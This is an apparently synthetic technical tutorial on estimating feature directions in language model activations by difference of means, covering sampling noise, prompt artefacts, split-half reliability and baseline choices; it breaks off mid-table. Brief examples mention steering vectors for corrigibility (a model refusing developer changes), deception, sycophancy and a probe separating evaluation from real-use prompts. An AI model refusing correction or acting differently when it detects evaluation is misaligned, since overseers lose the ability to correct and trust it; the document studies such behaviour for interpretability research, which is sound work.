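# Estimating feature directions from language model activations: noise in the difference of means and how to correct it

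## What is a feature direction, and how does subtracting averages estimate it?

A feature direction is a direction in a neural network's internal vector space along which a concept, such as sentiment or truthfulness, appears to vary. To estimate one in a language model, researchers usually run the model on texts that show the concept and texts that do not, average the model's internal vectors within each group, and subtract the second average from the first. They use this difference of means to detect the concept inside the model, to push the model's output towards it, or to remove it from the computation. But the estimate comes from a limited set of chosen texts, so it reflects chance variation and bias in the selection as well as the concept.

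### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL (2019). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes an update from the vector there and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the vector there. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the residual-stream vector at one layer and token position for a given text. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

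This design does not require a concept to correspond to a direction. The idea that many concepts do comes from older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". The general form of this idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some features do. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute at all, because finding a feature without a linear direction doesn't rule out others that have one. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data behind each claim, and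 to say whether a linear readout can only recover the concept or whether the model also uses it to produce its output. Estimates need the same caution, because subtracting two averages always gives a vector, even for a concept that has no direction.

### The formula and one contrast pair

Write $a(x)$ for the activation on text $x$, $D_+$ for the texts with the concept and $D_-$ for those without it. The difference of means is

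$$\hat d = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} a(x).$$

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) gives this general form, in which the two sets need not match or have equal size. When the texts do come in pairs, subtracting within each pair and then averaging the differences gives the same vector, so any advantage of pairing comes from the choice of texts.

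A contrast pair is two texts that match as closely as possible except for the concept. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. One behaviour they studied is corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or modify the system. In one question, the model reads that its developers would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and it can consent (option A) or refuse (option B). The researcher runs the model on the question twice, once with the letter A appended and once with B, and records the activation at the answer letter each time. The two texts are identical before that letter, and so are their activations, because the activations at each position depend only on the text up to and including that position. Subtracting the B activation from the A activation gives the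 difference for this pair. Averaging the differences over 290 such questions gives the corrigibility vector.

The answer letter is a sensible place to measure activations because it commits the model to a position. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue from there, it typically justified whichever answer it had supposedly given. To choose a layer, they steered with the vector from each one in turn. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the effect was largest around layer 13. About a third of the way through the layers, activations for the two kinds of answer began to separate by behaviour, and not only by letter.

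The best token position for reading activations depends on the text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used activations from the punctuation mark at the end of each true or false statement. They did this after swapping individual activations between a true and a false version of a prompt and finding that swaps at the end of the statement strongly changed the model's true-or-false answer.

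### Other ways to get a direction from the same data

The averaging method grew out of a simpler one that uses a single pair of prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced this simpler method as Activation Addition, in which the pair can be as small as the words "Love" and "Hate". The researcher pads the two prompts to the same number of tokens, subtracts their activations at one layer, multiplies the result by a coefficient and adds it to the activations of another prompt. At the best layer, adding a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt raised the share of GPT-2-XL completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. One pair can therefore be enough to steer a model, but it is a poor basis for saying what the vector represents, because every other difference between the two prompts also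 enters the vector at full weight.

Contrastive Activation Addition is the many-pair method from the slang example. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour. They say that using many diverse pairs reduces noise, and that matching the two sides of each pair closely cancels confounding variables. A dataset can have either benefit without the other.

A third method replaces the average with the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors spreads out most. *Representation Engineering* (2023) takes differences between paired activations, flips the sign of every other difference when the target is a behaviour such as honesty, and uses the first principal component of the result as its "reading vector". Flipping the signs turns a shift shared by all pairs into spread, which the first principal component can capture. Typically 5 to 128 stimuli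 are enough. If the pair differences mostly agree, the component lies close to their mean. If an unrelated property varies between pairs by more than the concept shifts the activations, the component can follow that property instead. In a mean, the property's positive and negative values would largely cancel.

A logistic probe is a classifier whose weights are fitted to best separate the two groups of activations, and its weight vector serves as the estimated direction. Marks and Tegmark explain why this can miss the direction one wants. Suppose truth varies along one direction and another feature varies independently of truth along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first. Variation in the other feature then changes measurements along the truth direction, so the weights that best separate true from false statements are tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces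 the interference. The difference of means avoids this tilt because the other feature has the same average in both groups and cancels when the averages are subtracted.

How much the two methods disagree depends on the data. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports mean similarities between the logistic and mean-difference directions. For compassion, they were 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, they were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such hard cases. That is reasonable advice for building a classifier, but on Marks and Tegmark's argument, the logistic direction's tilt away from the mean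 difference is an error when the goal is to learn how the concept moves the activations.

### Detecting, steering and removing

To detect a concept, researchers take the dot product of a new activation with the direction and treat a high value as a sign that the concept is present. To steer, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scale the direction so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it. To remove a concept, researchers subtract from each activation $h$ its component along the direction, leaving $h - (h \cdot \hat v)\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1. If the model then does no worse on a task that needs the concept, the direction was not necessary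 for that task.

A direction can be good at detecting a feature but bad at steering the model, or the reverse. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better at steering them. They found the opposite for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment across layers and models. The best direction for detecting differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations, and directions closer to the difference of means tended to steer better.

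Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that directions for different concepts may not be perpendicular, in which case moving along one also changes the other. Some unwanted effects of steering would therefore remain even with a perfect estimate.

### What the estimate contains

If the linear hypothesis holds, an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a version that singles out the concept of interest:

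$$x = \alpha v + \sum_i \beta_i u_i.$$

Here $v$ is the true feature direction, with length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the concept in this text. The $u_i$ are the directions of everything else the model encodes, with strengths $\beta_i$. Averaging and subtracting act on each coefficient separately, so the difference of means equals $v$ times the gap in average $\alpha$, plus the sum of each $u_i$ times the gap in average $\beta_i$.

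Those other gaps can be nonzero for two reasons. The two kinds of text may really differ in feature $i$, so that the gap would persist with unlimited texts of the same kind. Or the kinds may not differ, and the particular texts in the sample happen to. Separating the two gives

$$\hat d = \underbrace{\delta v}_{\text{concept difference}} + \underbrace{b}_{\text{prompt artefact}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{sampling noise}}$$

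where $\delta$ is the gap in $\alpha$ with unlimited data, $b$ collects the lasting gaps in all the other features, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains because the sample is finite. (Chance variation in $\alpha$ is part of $\varepsilon$ too, but it lies along $v$ and mostly affects the length of the estimate.)

Nuisance variation, meaning variation in topic, length, style and the like that has nothing to do with the concept, adds noise to the estimate if it is balanced between the two sets on average, and an artefact if it is not. The answer letters are an example. Let $\ell$ be the part of a pair's difference that comes merely from reading an A where the other text has a B, and let $p$ be the share of questions on which A is the answer that shows the behaviour. The pairs with A contribute $+\ell$ and those with B contribute $-\ell$, so the average contains $(2p-1)\ell$. If A always shows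 the behaviour, all of $\ell$ stays in the estimate. If A shows it 70% of the time, 40% of $\ell$ stays, and this is an artefact because adding questions does not reduce it. If a coin toss decides the order of the options for each of 290 questions, the leftover is typically about 6% of $\ell$, and this is noise because it shrinks as the number of questions grows. With exactly 145 questions each way, the term is zero.

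Using more examples reduces the noise but not the artefact. Suppose the concept difference has length 1, the artefact has length 0.5, and the noise with 100 examples has length 1, all perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true direction is then 0.67. The noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples; *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the corresponding rate for the variance that randomly sampled comparison examples contribute. With 10,000 examples, the noise has length 0.1 and the similarity is 0.89. Adding more examples cannot raise the similarity above 0.894, because the artefact stays the same length.

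Common checks on a direction mostly test for noise. Bhattarai and Alhanai divide the squared length of the difference of means by the total variance within the two sets. In simulated data, this signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the estimate aligned with the true direction. But the simulated sets differed only in the distribution of the concept's strength, so they contained no artefact. In real data, a consistent artefact would usually lengthen the difference of means without adding variance within the sets, which would raise the ratio.

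Agreement among pairs also cannot reveal an unwanted component that all the pairs share. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) combines 5 pairs of instruction templates with 100 questions and splits the variance of the 500 difference vectors into additive parts, including one for the template and one for the question. The split helps assess noise, because question effects average out over 100 questions but template effects over only 5 template pairs. The 500 vectors therefore reduce noise less than 500 independent examples would. However, anything common to all 500 vectors is part of their mean and does not contribute to their variance.

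An exact replication does not remove the artefact or the noise either, because it uses the same texts. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for experiments of this kind, recomputed Marks and Tegmark's truth direction from the same sets of statements about cities. It obtained steering effects of 0.88 and 0.98, where the original had 0.85 and 0.97. This confirms the calculation, but not that the direction is free of the artefact or the noise.

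Close pairing removes whatever the two texts share, but how much they share varies between datasets. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the two texts differ only in whether the opening instruction describes the assistant as honest or deceptive, and the activations come from the identical, unfinished factual sentence that follows. The content of the fact largely cancels, but the effect of the word "deceptive" in the instruction does not. Their high-stakes pairs are matched more loosely. One pair contrasts a request for help designing a park with a request to assess the risk of a dam failing. Averaged over 1,500 examples per class, such differences in topic may well cancel. An urgent tone probably will not, since it tends to accompany high stakes, and whether it belongs in $\delta v$ or in $b$ depends on what the researcher means by "high stakes".

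## How noisy is a difference of means, and how many examples are enough?

The number of contrast pairs needed to reduce sampling noise to a given level depends on how much the pairs differ from one another relative to the shift they have in common. A researcher can calculate this number from the ratio of the two.

### The expected error

Let $d_i$ be the activation difference within pair $i$, and let $\mu$ be the average difference that unlimited pairs of the same kind would give. In the earlier notation, $\mu = \delta v + b$, where $\delta v$ is the concept difference and $b$ is any prompt artefact. The difference of means $\hat d$ is the average of $d_i$ over $n$ pairs, and its sampling noise is $\varepsilon = \hat d - \mu$.

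Suppose the pairs are independent. If the differences have variance $\sigma_j^2$ in coordinate $j$, their average has variance $\sigma_j^2/n$ there. The squared length of the noise is the sum of its squared coordinates, so its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat d - \mu\|^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sigma_j^2 = \frac{T}{n}.$$

Here $T$ is the total variance of the pair differences, which is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of their covariance matrix. The result holds even if the distribution isn't bell-shaped or the coordinates are correlated.

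Getting from a length to an angle takes one approximation. The noise averages to zero, so the dot product of $\hat d$ and $\mu$ is $\|\mu\|^2$ on average, while the squared length of $\hat d$ is $\|\mu\|^2 + T/n$ on average. Putting both averages into the formula for cosine similarity gives

$$\cos(\hat d, \mu) \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + T/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/n}}, \qquad r = \frac{T}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

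Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, tested the same kind of approximation for the cosine between two independent estimates. In each of 11 simulated settings, the average cosine was within 0.0015 of the prediction.

The running example uses $r = 25$, so the noise in a single pair is about five times as long as the shared shift. Averaging 25 pairs shrinks the noise to about the length of the shift, and the estimate then has a cosine of 0.71 with $\mu$ (45 degrees). With 100 pairs the cosine is 0.89 (27 degrees), and with 400 it is 0.97 (14 degrees). Solving the formula for $n$ shows that a cosine of $c$ needs $r\,c^2/(1-c^2)$ pairs. For $r = 25$, that is 107 pairs for a cosine of 0.9, 231 for 0.95 and about 1,230 for 0.99.

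These are cosines with the limiting direction $\mu$, which is the direction of the concept only if there is no artefact.

### Why small errors add up

Small errors in each coordinate can combine into a large error in the difference of means. Activations in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model have 4,096 coordinates. Suppose the concept shifts them by a vector of length 10, and the pair differences have a standard deviation of 0.78 in every coordinate. Then $T$ is about 2,500 and $r$ is 25. After averaging 25 pairs, the typical error in one coordinate is 0.16. Together, 4,096 errors of that size make a vector of length $\sqrt{4096} \times 0.16$, or about 10, which is as long as the shift.

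Almost all of this noise is perpendicular to the shift, because the shift is only one direction among thousands. The estimate's component along $\mu$ is therefore nearly correct, at about 10, but the noise adds a perpendicular component of about 10, which makes the total length about 14.

As the sample grows, the extra length disappears. When Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards various personas and traits in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, adding examples made the raw activation differences smaller but improved steering, and vectors from larger datasets worked at larger coefficients. The formula suggests this is because, at the same coefficient, small-sample and large-sample vectors push the activations about equally far along $\mu$, but the small-sample vector also pushes them further in unrelated directions.

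A long difference of means is weak evidence of a strong concept. Varshney simulated activations with 2,048 coordinates and 256 examples per class, and measured the distance between the class means in units of one coordinate's standard deviation. The raw estimate was 5.00 when the true distance was 3, and still 4.03 when the true distance was 0.5. Subtracting the expected contribution of noise from the squared length brought the estimates to 2.99 and 0.44. In 31% of the runs with a true distance of 0.5, the subtraction gave a negative number, which Varshney set to zero.

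The same subtraction gives a usable estimate of $r$. Let $\hat T$ be the total variance of the pair differences in the sample. Then

$$\hat r = \frac{\hat T}{\|\hat d\|^2 - \hat T/n}.$$

A researcher can calculate this from a pilot sample and then decide how many pairs to collect. Leaving out the subtraction would lead them to collect too few. In the running example, a pilot of 50 pairs would give an $r$ of about 17 instead of 25, so the researcher would plan for about 154 pairs to reach a cosine of 0.95 when they actually need 231.

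Real values of $r$ can be much lower than 25. Varshney also compared 256 harmful requests with 256 harmless ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the measurements give an $r$ between about 0.8 and 2.8, depending on the layer. Even with an $r$ of 2.8, 25 examples of each kind would give a cosine of 0.95. But the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so some of the distance between the means may reflect differences in style. Such differences would lower $r$ without bringing the estimate any closer to the concept.

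### What matching does to the noise

Matching the two texts in a pair reduces $T$. If $T_+$ and $T_-$ are the total variances of the activations with and without the concept, and $C$ is the covariance between the two members of a pair, summed over coordinates, then

$$T = T_+ + T_- - 2C.$$

$C$ is zero for unmatched texts and grows as the activations of paired texts become more strongly correlated. If the two classes have equal variance and the correlation within pairs is 0.9, $T$ drops to a tenth of its unmatched value. The researcher then needs a tenth as many pairs for the same accuracy, provided matching leaves $\mu$ unchanged.

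Any difference within pairs that varies from pair to pair still adds to $T$. In the answer-letter example, deciding the order of the options by coin toss adds $\|\ell\|^2$ to $T$.

### The 1/N law for concept activation vectors

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, ICML 2026) studies this kind of noise. A concept activation vector is a feature direction estimated by comparing examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped things, with random examples. Concept examples are usually scarce (Broden, a widely used image collection, has about 50 per concept on average), while random images are easy to get. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore keep the concept examples fixed and ask how the vector varies with the choice of $N$ random examples.

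If the random examples are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, the total variance of the difference of means is exactly the total variance of a single random example divided by $N$. The proof is the $T/n$ argument with only one of the two means random.

For logistic regression, the variance also falls approximately in proportion to $1/N$ when $N$ is large, but this result requires stronger assumptions. The random examples must lie on all sides of the concept mean, extremely large activations must be rare, and the fitted weights and intercept must converge as $N$ grows.

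Treating the concept examples as fixed omits their noise from the calculation, but the estimate still contains that noise. When both sets are random samples, the expected squared error is $T_+/n_+ + T_-/n_-$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of examples. Suppose each set has 50 examples and the same variance, and the cosine with the limiting direction is 0.71. Adding unlimited random examples only halves the squared error, which raises the cosine to 0.82. Raising it further requires more concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the vectors became more stable as the number of concept examples grew, in image, text, tabular and image-text models.

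The main experiments varied $N$ from 10 to 300. At each size they computed 50 vectors from separate random samples, summed the variances of the coordinates and fitted the curve $a/N + b$. The theorem for the difference of means implies that $b$ is zero. In two layers of BERT, a text model, the fitted curves were $2.42/N$ and $3.27/N$, with $b$ below one millionth. In one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, the curve was $7.24/N + 0.011$. In that layer, $b$ was about 0.10 for logistic regression and 0.49 for a support vector machine, another linear classifier.

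The law fit less well in a small network that predicts income. For the concept "male" in one layer, the difference-of-means curve was $8.44/N + 0.209$, so at 300 examples the constant was about seven times as large as the $8.44/N$ term. Independent sampling cannot produce this constant in a difference of means, so it probably comes from the experimental procedure or the curve fitting.

These curves alone don't show how accurate a direction is, because the variance is in squared units of the layer's activations and must be compared with $\|\mu\|^2$ to give an angle.

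### Several runs or one large sample

A score calculated from the vector can still vary after the vector itself has become stable. The usual score for concept activation vectors, the TCAV score, is the share of inputs from a class for which a small step along the vector raises the model's output for that class. With photographs of zebras and a vector for stripes, a score near 1 means that a small step along the vector raises the "zebra" output for almost every photograph. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the effect on a single input falls as $1/N$, but the variance of the TCAV score often levels off.

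They attribute this to the score counting only signs. When the limiting vector has no effect on an input, the remaining noise determines whether the measured effect is positive or negative, however small that noise is, so the sign is as uncertain with 300 random examples as with 10. The signs on such inputs also do not reliably cancel out, because the same noisy vector scores all of them.

Averaging the scores from several independent runs makes the result more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random images among a varying number of runs, and the variance of the average score fell as the number of runs rose. They recommend many runs of modest size for a stable score, and a single run with as many examples as possible for a stable vector.

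Averaging the score over many small runs can make it stable, but the average converges to the score that small-sample vectors typically give, which can differ from the score of an accurate vector. For example, if an accurate vector has a weak positive effect on an input, that input always counts towards the score. With noisy vectors, it might count only 60% of the time.

For the direction itself, dividing a fixed sample into runs gains nothing. Split $n$ pairs into $s$ runs of $m = n/s$ pairs, compute the difference of means in each run, and average the results:

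$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{run } k} d_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

Splitting a sample into $s$ equal runs and averaging their difference vectors gives exactly the vector that the full sample gives. Averaging divides the variance by $s$, but each run has $s$ times the variance of the full sample, so extra runs improve the direction only if they use new examples. In the running example, the vector from a run of 100 pairs has a cosine of 0.89 with the limiting direction, and the average of four such vectors has a cosine of 0.97, the same as one run of 400 pairs. Scaling each run's vector to length 1 before averaging changes the weights slightly but adds no information.

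### How fast steering vectors settle

Braun measured convergence in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 36 datasets of questions about behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each contrast pair combined one question with two opposite answers. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 for each size, and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs were enough for most datasets, and used 250 in the other experiments. The vectors also converged faster on datasets where steering worked better.

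The subsets, however, came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the two vectors share some of their noise. For a subset of $m$ pairs out of $N$, the expected cosine is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r/N}{1 + r/m}}.$$

If there were no true difference, $\mu$ would be zero, $r$ would be infinite and the cosine would be $\sqrt{m/N}$. A subset of 100 pairs would still have a cosine of about 0.45 with the reference, and a subset of 150 would have 0.55.

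Braun's cosines are well above those values, so most of the datasets do contain a consistent difference. By the formula, a cosine above 0.9 with 100 pairs implies an $r$ of at most 31, and a cosine above 0.95 with 150 pairs implies at most 24. At those limits, the cosine with the limiting direction would be 0.87 for 100 pairs and 0.93 for 150, so the overlap inflates the cosines only a little here. Braun's 250 pairs should give a cosine with the limiting direction of about 0.95 or better on most datasets. The inflation is much larger when the signal is weak. With an $r$ of 500, a subset of 100 pairs would have a cosine of 0.58 with the reference but only 0.41 with the limiting direction.

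Other prompts needed far fewer pairs. In one variant, Braun left out the answers and put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question. On most datasets, vectors from 10 pairs then had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference, which implies an $r$ of about 1 or less. The two texts in each pair differ only in the instruction, so their difference varies little from pair to pair, but any side effect the instructions share stays in $\mu$.

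Overlap between samples may also affect a related result. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report that vectors computed from 5 to 30 random examples vary widely, while those computed from 200 to 500 agree with a cosine above 0.99. Two independent samples of 200 would agree that closely only if $r$ were about 2 or less. But each dataset has 1,000 examples, so two random draws of 500 share 250 examples on average.

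Bootstrapping has a similar problem. A bootstrap sample draws as many examples as the original with replacement, so some examples repeat and others are left out. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 such samples to check directions for moral themes, such as care and harm, and counts a direction as stable if the bootstrap directions have an average cosine above 0.8 with the full-data direction. Early layers scored between 0.74 and 0.80. For a difference of means, even pure noise would give 0.71, and a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 would correspond to a cosine of only 0.66 with the limiting direction.

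### Comparing two halves

Two vectors from disjoint sets of pairs share no noise if the pairs are independent. Suppose a researcher splits $n$ pairs at random into two halves, computes the difference of means in each, and finds a cosine of $c$ between them. Each half has $n/2$ pairs, so

$$c \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2r/n}.$$

The cosine of each half with the limiting direction is $1/\sqrt{1 + 2r/n}$, which is $\sqrt{c}$. The researcher can thus estimate the agreement with an unknown direction from the agreement between two known vectors. The full sample is better than either half, and eliminating $r/n$ from the formulas gives its cosine with the limiting direction as

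$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{1 + c}}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown correction, which psychologists developed to estimate the reliability of tests. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes its use in comparing models with brain measurements. Researchers average $2c/(1+c)$ over many random splits, set the average to zero if it is negative, and take the square root.

The table compares the methods for a sample of 100 pairs.

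| Comparison | No true difference | $r = 500$ | $r = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs with the limiting direction | undefined | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 100 pairs with 500 that include them | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Bootstrap sample with the original 100 pairs | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| One half with the other half | 0 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| The two halves after the correction | 0 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Varshney tested the split-half formula on the Qwen activations for harmful and harmless requests. Across six layers, the measured cosine between halves ranged from 0.979 to 0.994, and the formula was always within 0.0008 of the measured value. After the correction, the directions computed from all 256 examples per class have cosines of about 0.995 to 0.998 with the directions that unlimited examples would give.

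The cosine between halves is also a baseline for comparing directions from different models. Varshney tested whether the direction changes under quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. With 89 prompts per class, the direction in a 4-bit copy of the model had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Directions from two halves of the data within the 4-bit copy had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits, so noise alone is an unlikely explanation for the 0.965. The test is strict because both versions processed the same prompts and so shared much of their noise. For an 8-bit copy, the cosine with the original was 0.9999, and Varshney detected no change.

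A single split can mislead, so it is better to average over many. In Varshney's simulation with the same number of examples and equally strong noise in every direction, the standard deviation of the split-half cosine was only 0.0006. The spread was larger in the 4-bit model, probably because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

The halves must also be independent, so examples that share a source, such as a speaker or a template, should stay in the same half. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, had 800 recordings per emotion but only ten speakers. Kuli computed the direction for anger in a speech model from two separate groups of speakers, and the cosine between the two estimates was just 0.65.

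Even when the halves are independent, comparing their directions measures only repeatability, so a stable artefact can pass the test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports an extreme case for a direction that separates prompts presenting a task as an evaluation from prompts presenting it as real use. Two directions from disjoint halves of the tasks, with the same wording around each task, had a cosine of 0.9995. The cosine was 0.37 when the wording changed.

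## What should be averaged, and what should be subtracted?

Two researchers who start from the same texts can get different directions, because each has to choose which token positions to use, how much weight to give each text, and what to subtract. The first two choices mostly affect the noise and artefacts in the estimate. The third can also change which concept the vector represents.

### Last token or all tokens

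A text of 200 tokens gives 200 activations at each layer. Most researchers either keep the last one or average them all. The model has processed the whole text by the last token, but the activation there also reflects details of that position, such as a closing punctuation mark. Averaging dilutes those details, but it also dilutes the concept if many of the activations do not reflect it.

Suppose the concept shifts the last token's activation by some vector, and shifts a fraction $f$ of the text's $m$ token activations by the same vector. Averaging over all the tokens multiplies the shift by $f$ and, if the noise is independent across tokens, divides the noise variance by $m$. Averaging therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio when $f$ is greater than $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 10% for 100 tokens. But nearby tokens share much of their noise. If averaging 100 tokens reduces the variance only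 as much as averaging 4 independent ones, the concept must shift more than half of the tokens for averaging to help.

The better choice therefore depends on which tokens carry the concept. The language of a text shows on nearly every token, and *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging gave better language vectors than the last token. *EPSVec* (2026), which builds vectors for the overall character of a dataset, also got more stable results from averaging. The last token did better in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), where the prompt asked a small Llama model to identify the emotion in a text. The agreement between clusters of last-token activations and the emotion labels was 0.171, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging over the text lowered it to 0.045, probably because the model forms its answer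 at the end of the prompt.

The best position can also change from layer to layer. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) read activations at the concept word itself, because in early layers the model has not yet passed information about the word to later positions. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tested 512 concepts. With activations from one fixed chat-format token, 49.3% of the concepts were steerable. Choosing the token separately for each layer raised this to 78.2%.

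### Equal weight per example, topic or template

A plain average gives every example the same weight, so a topic with more examples counts for more. If the two sets have different mixes of topics, the difference of means also includes a difference between topics. Suppose 80 of 100 angry stories are about work and 20 are about family, while 100 calm stories have the opposite mix. The difference of means then includes 60% of the difference between work and family stories.

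Averaging within each topic first, and then across topics, removes this artefact but adds noise. In the example, 20 stories now get half the weight in each set's average, which raises the variance from differences between individual stories by 56%. If every topic has the same number of stories, both methods give the same average.

The same reasoning applies to templates, but reweighting requires more than one template. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used 100 text pairs per concept, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Averaging over 100 subjects reduces the noise from individual subjects. But every pair for a concept follows the same template, so we can't tell from these data how the direction would change with another sentence form.

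Averaging activations within each text, and then across texts, gives every text the same weight, whereas pooling all tokens gives longer texts more weight. If angry stories tend to be longer when they are about work, pooling shifts the angry average towards work even when each topic has the same number of stories.

### Raw or unit-length differences

Researchers who have contrast pairs can average the differences as they are, as *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does, or first scale each one to length 1. Scaling limits the influence of any one pair. If one difference out of 100 is 50 times as long as each of the others and all point roughly the same way, it supplies about a third of the raw sum but only 1% after scaling. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses scaling for this reason, although it averages gradients (the changes to the model's weights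 that would favour the concept) rather than activations.

Scaling each difference to unit length gives weak pairs too much weight. When the concept barely shows in a pair, the difference is short and mostly noise, yet after scaling it counts as much as a clear example. Scaling can also undo a cancellation that balanced data would otherwise guarantee. Suppose the concept shifts activations by (1, 0) and the answer letter shifts them by (0.5, 1), with the letter's shift added in half of the pairs and subtracted in the other half. The raw average is exactly (1, 0). The average of the unit-length differences has a cosine of only 0.97 with that direction, because the differences with the added shift are longer and scaling shrinks them more. Using more pairs does not remove this error. Raw differences are therefore the safer default for carefully balanced pairs, and if a few pairs are extreme,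 a robust average deals with them more directly than scaling does.

### The large component that all activations share

Something has to be subtracted because activations at a given layer are not centred on zero. They share a large common component, whatever the text is about. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation as

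$$a_i = \alpha_i f + c + v_i,$$

where $f$ is the feature direction, $\alpha_i$ its strength, $c$ the common component and $v_i$ everything else. Averaging many texts that show the concept shrinks the contribution of $v_i$ if it is random with mean zero, but leaves $c$ at full size. Mean-centring removes $c$ by subtracting the average activation on a sample of general text.

Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2-XL's activations on fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and found the vocabulary words closest to each average. Without centring, the top five words were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the science-fiction list included "interstellar".

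Centring also improved steering. In one experiment, researchers averaged activations on prompts that demonstrated a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to GPT-J-6B's activations to make it perform the task without examples. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French, and centring did not help at every layer.

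An ordinary difference of means needs no separate centring, because $c$ is in both averages and cancels, provided both come from the same layer and comparable positions. Wybitul and colleagues, who compare text with images, use the average over 100 assorted words as the text baseline and a plain grey image as the image baseline.

### How the contrast set changes the vector

Every baseline removes at least the common component. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) treats the average activation for sports stories as the sum of three vectors, for sports, stories and the common component. Subtracting the general average leaves the sports and stories vectors. In GPT-2-XL, the words closest to the result were mixed, including "swirling", "clenched" and "flames". Subtracting the average over stories of several genres instead left mainly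 the sports vector, and the closest words became "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard".

This example shows how much the choice can change a direction. Suppose the average activation for stories about calm has four perpendicular components: 10 units of the common component, 3 of story style, 1 of pleasantness and −1 of intensity. Anger and fear are unpleasant and intense (−1, 1), sadness and gloom are unpleasant and mild (−1, −1), and joy and excitement are pleasant and intense (1, 1).

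| Subtracted from the calm average | Common | Story | Pleasantness | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
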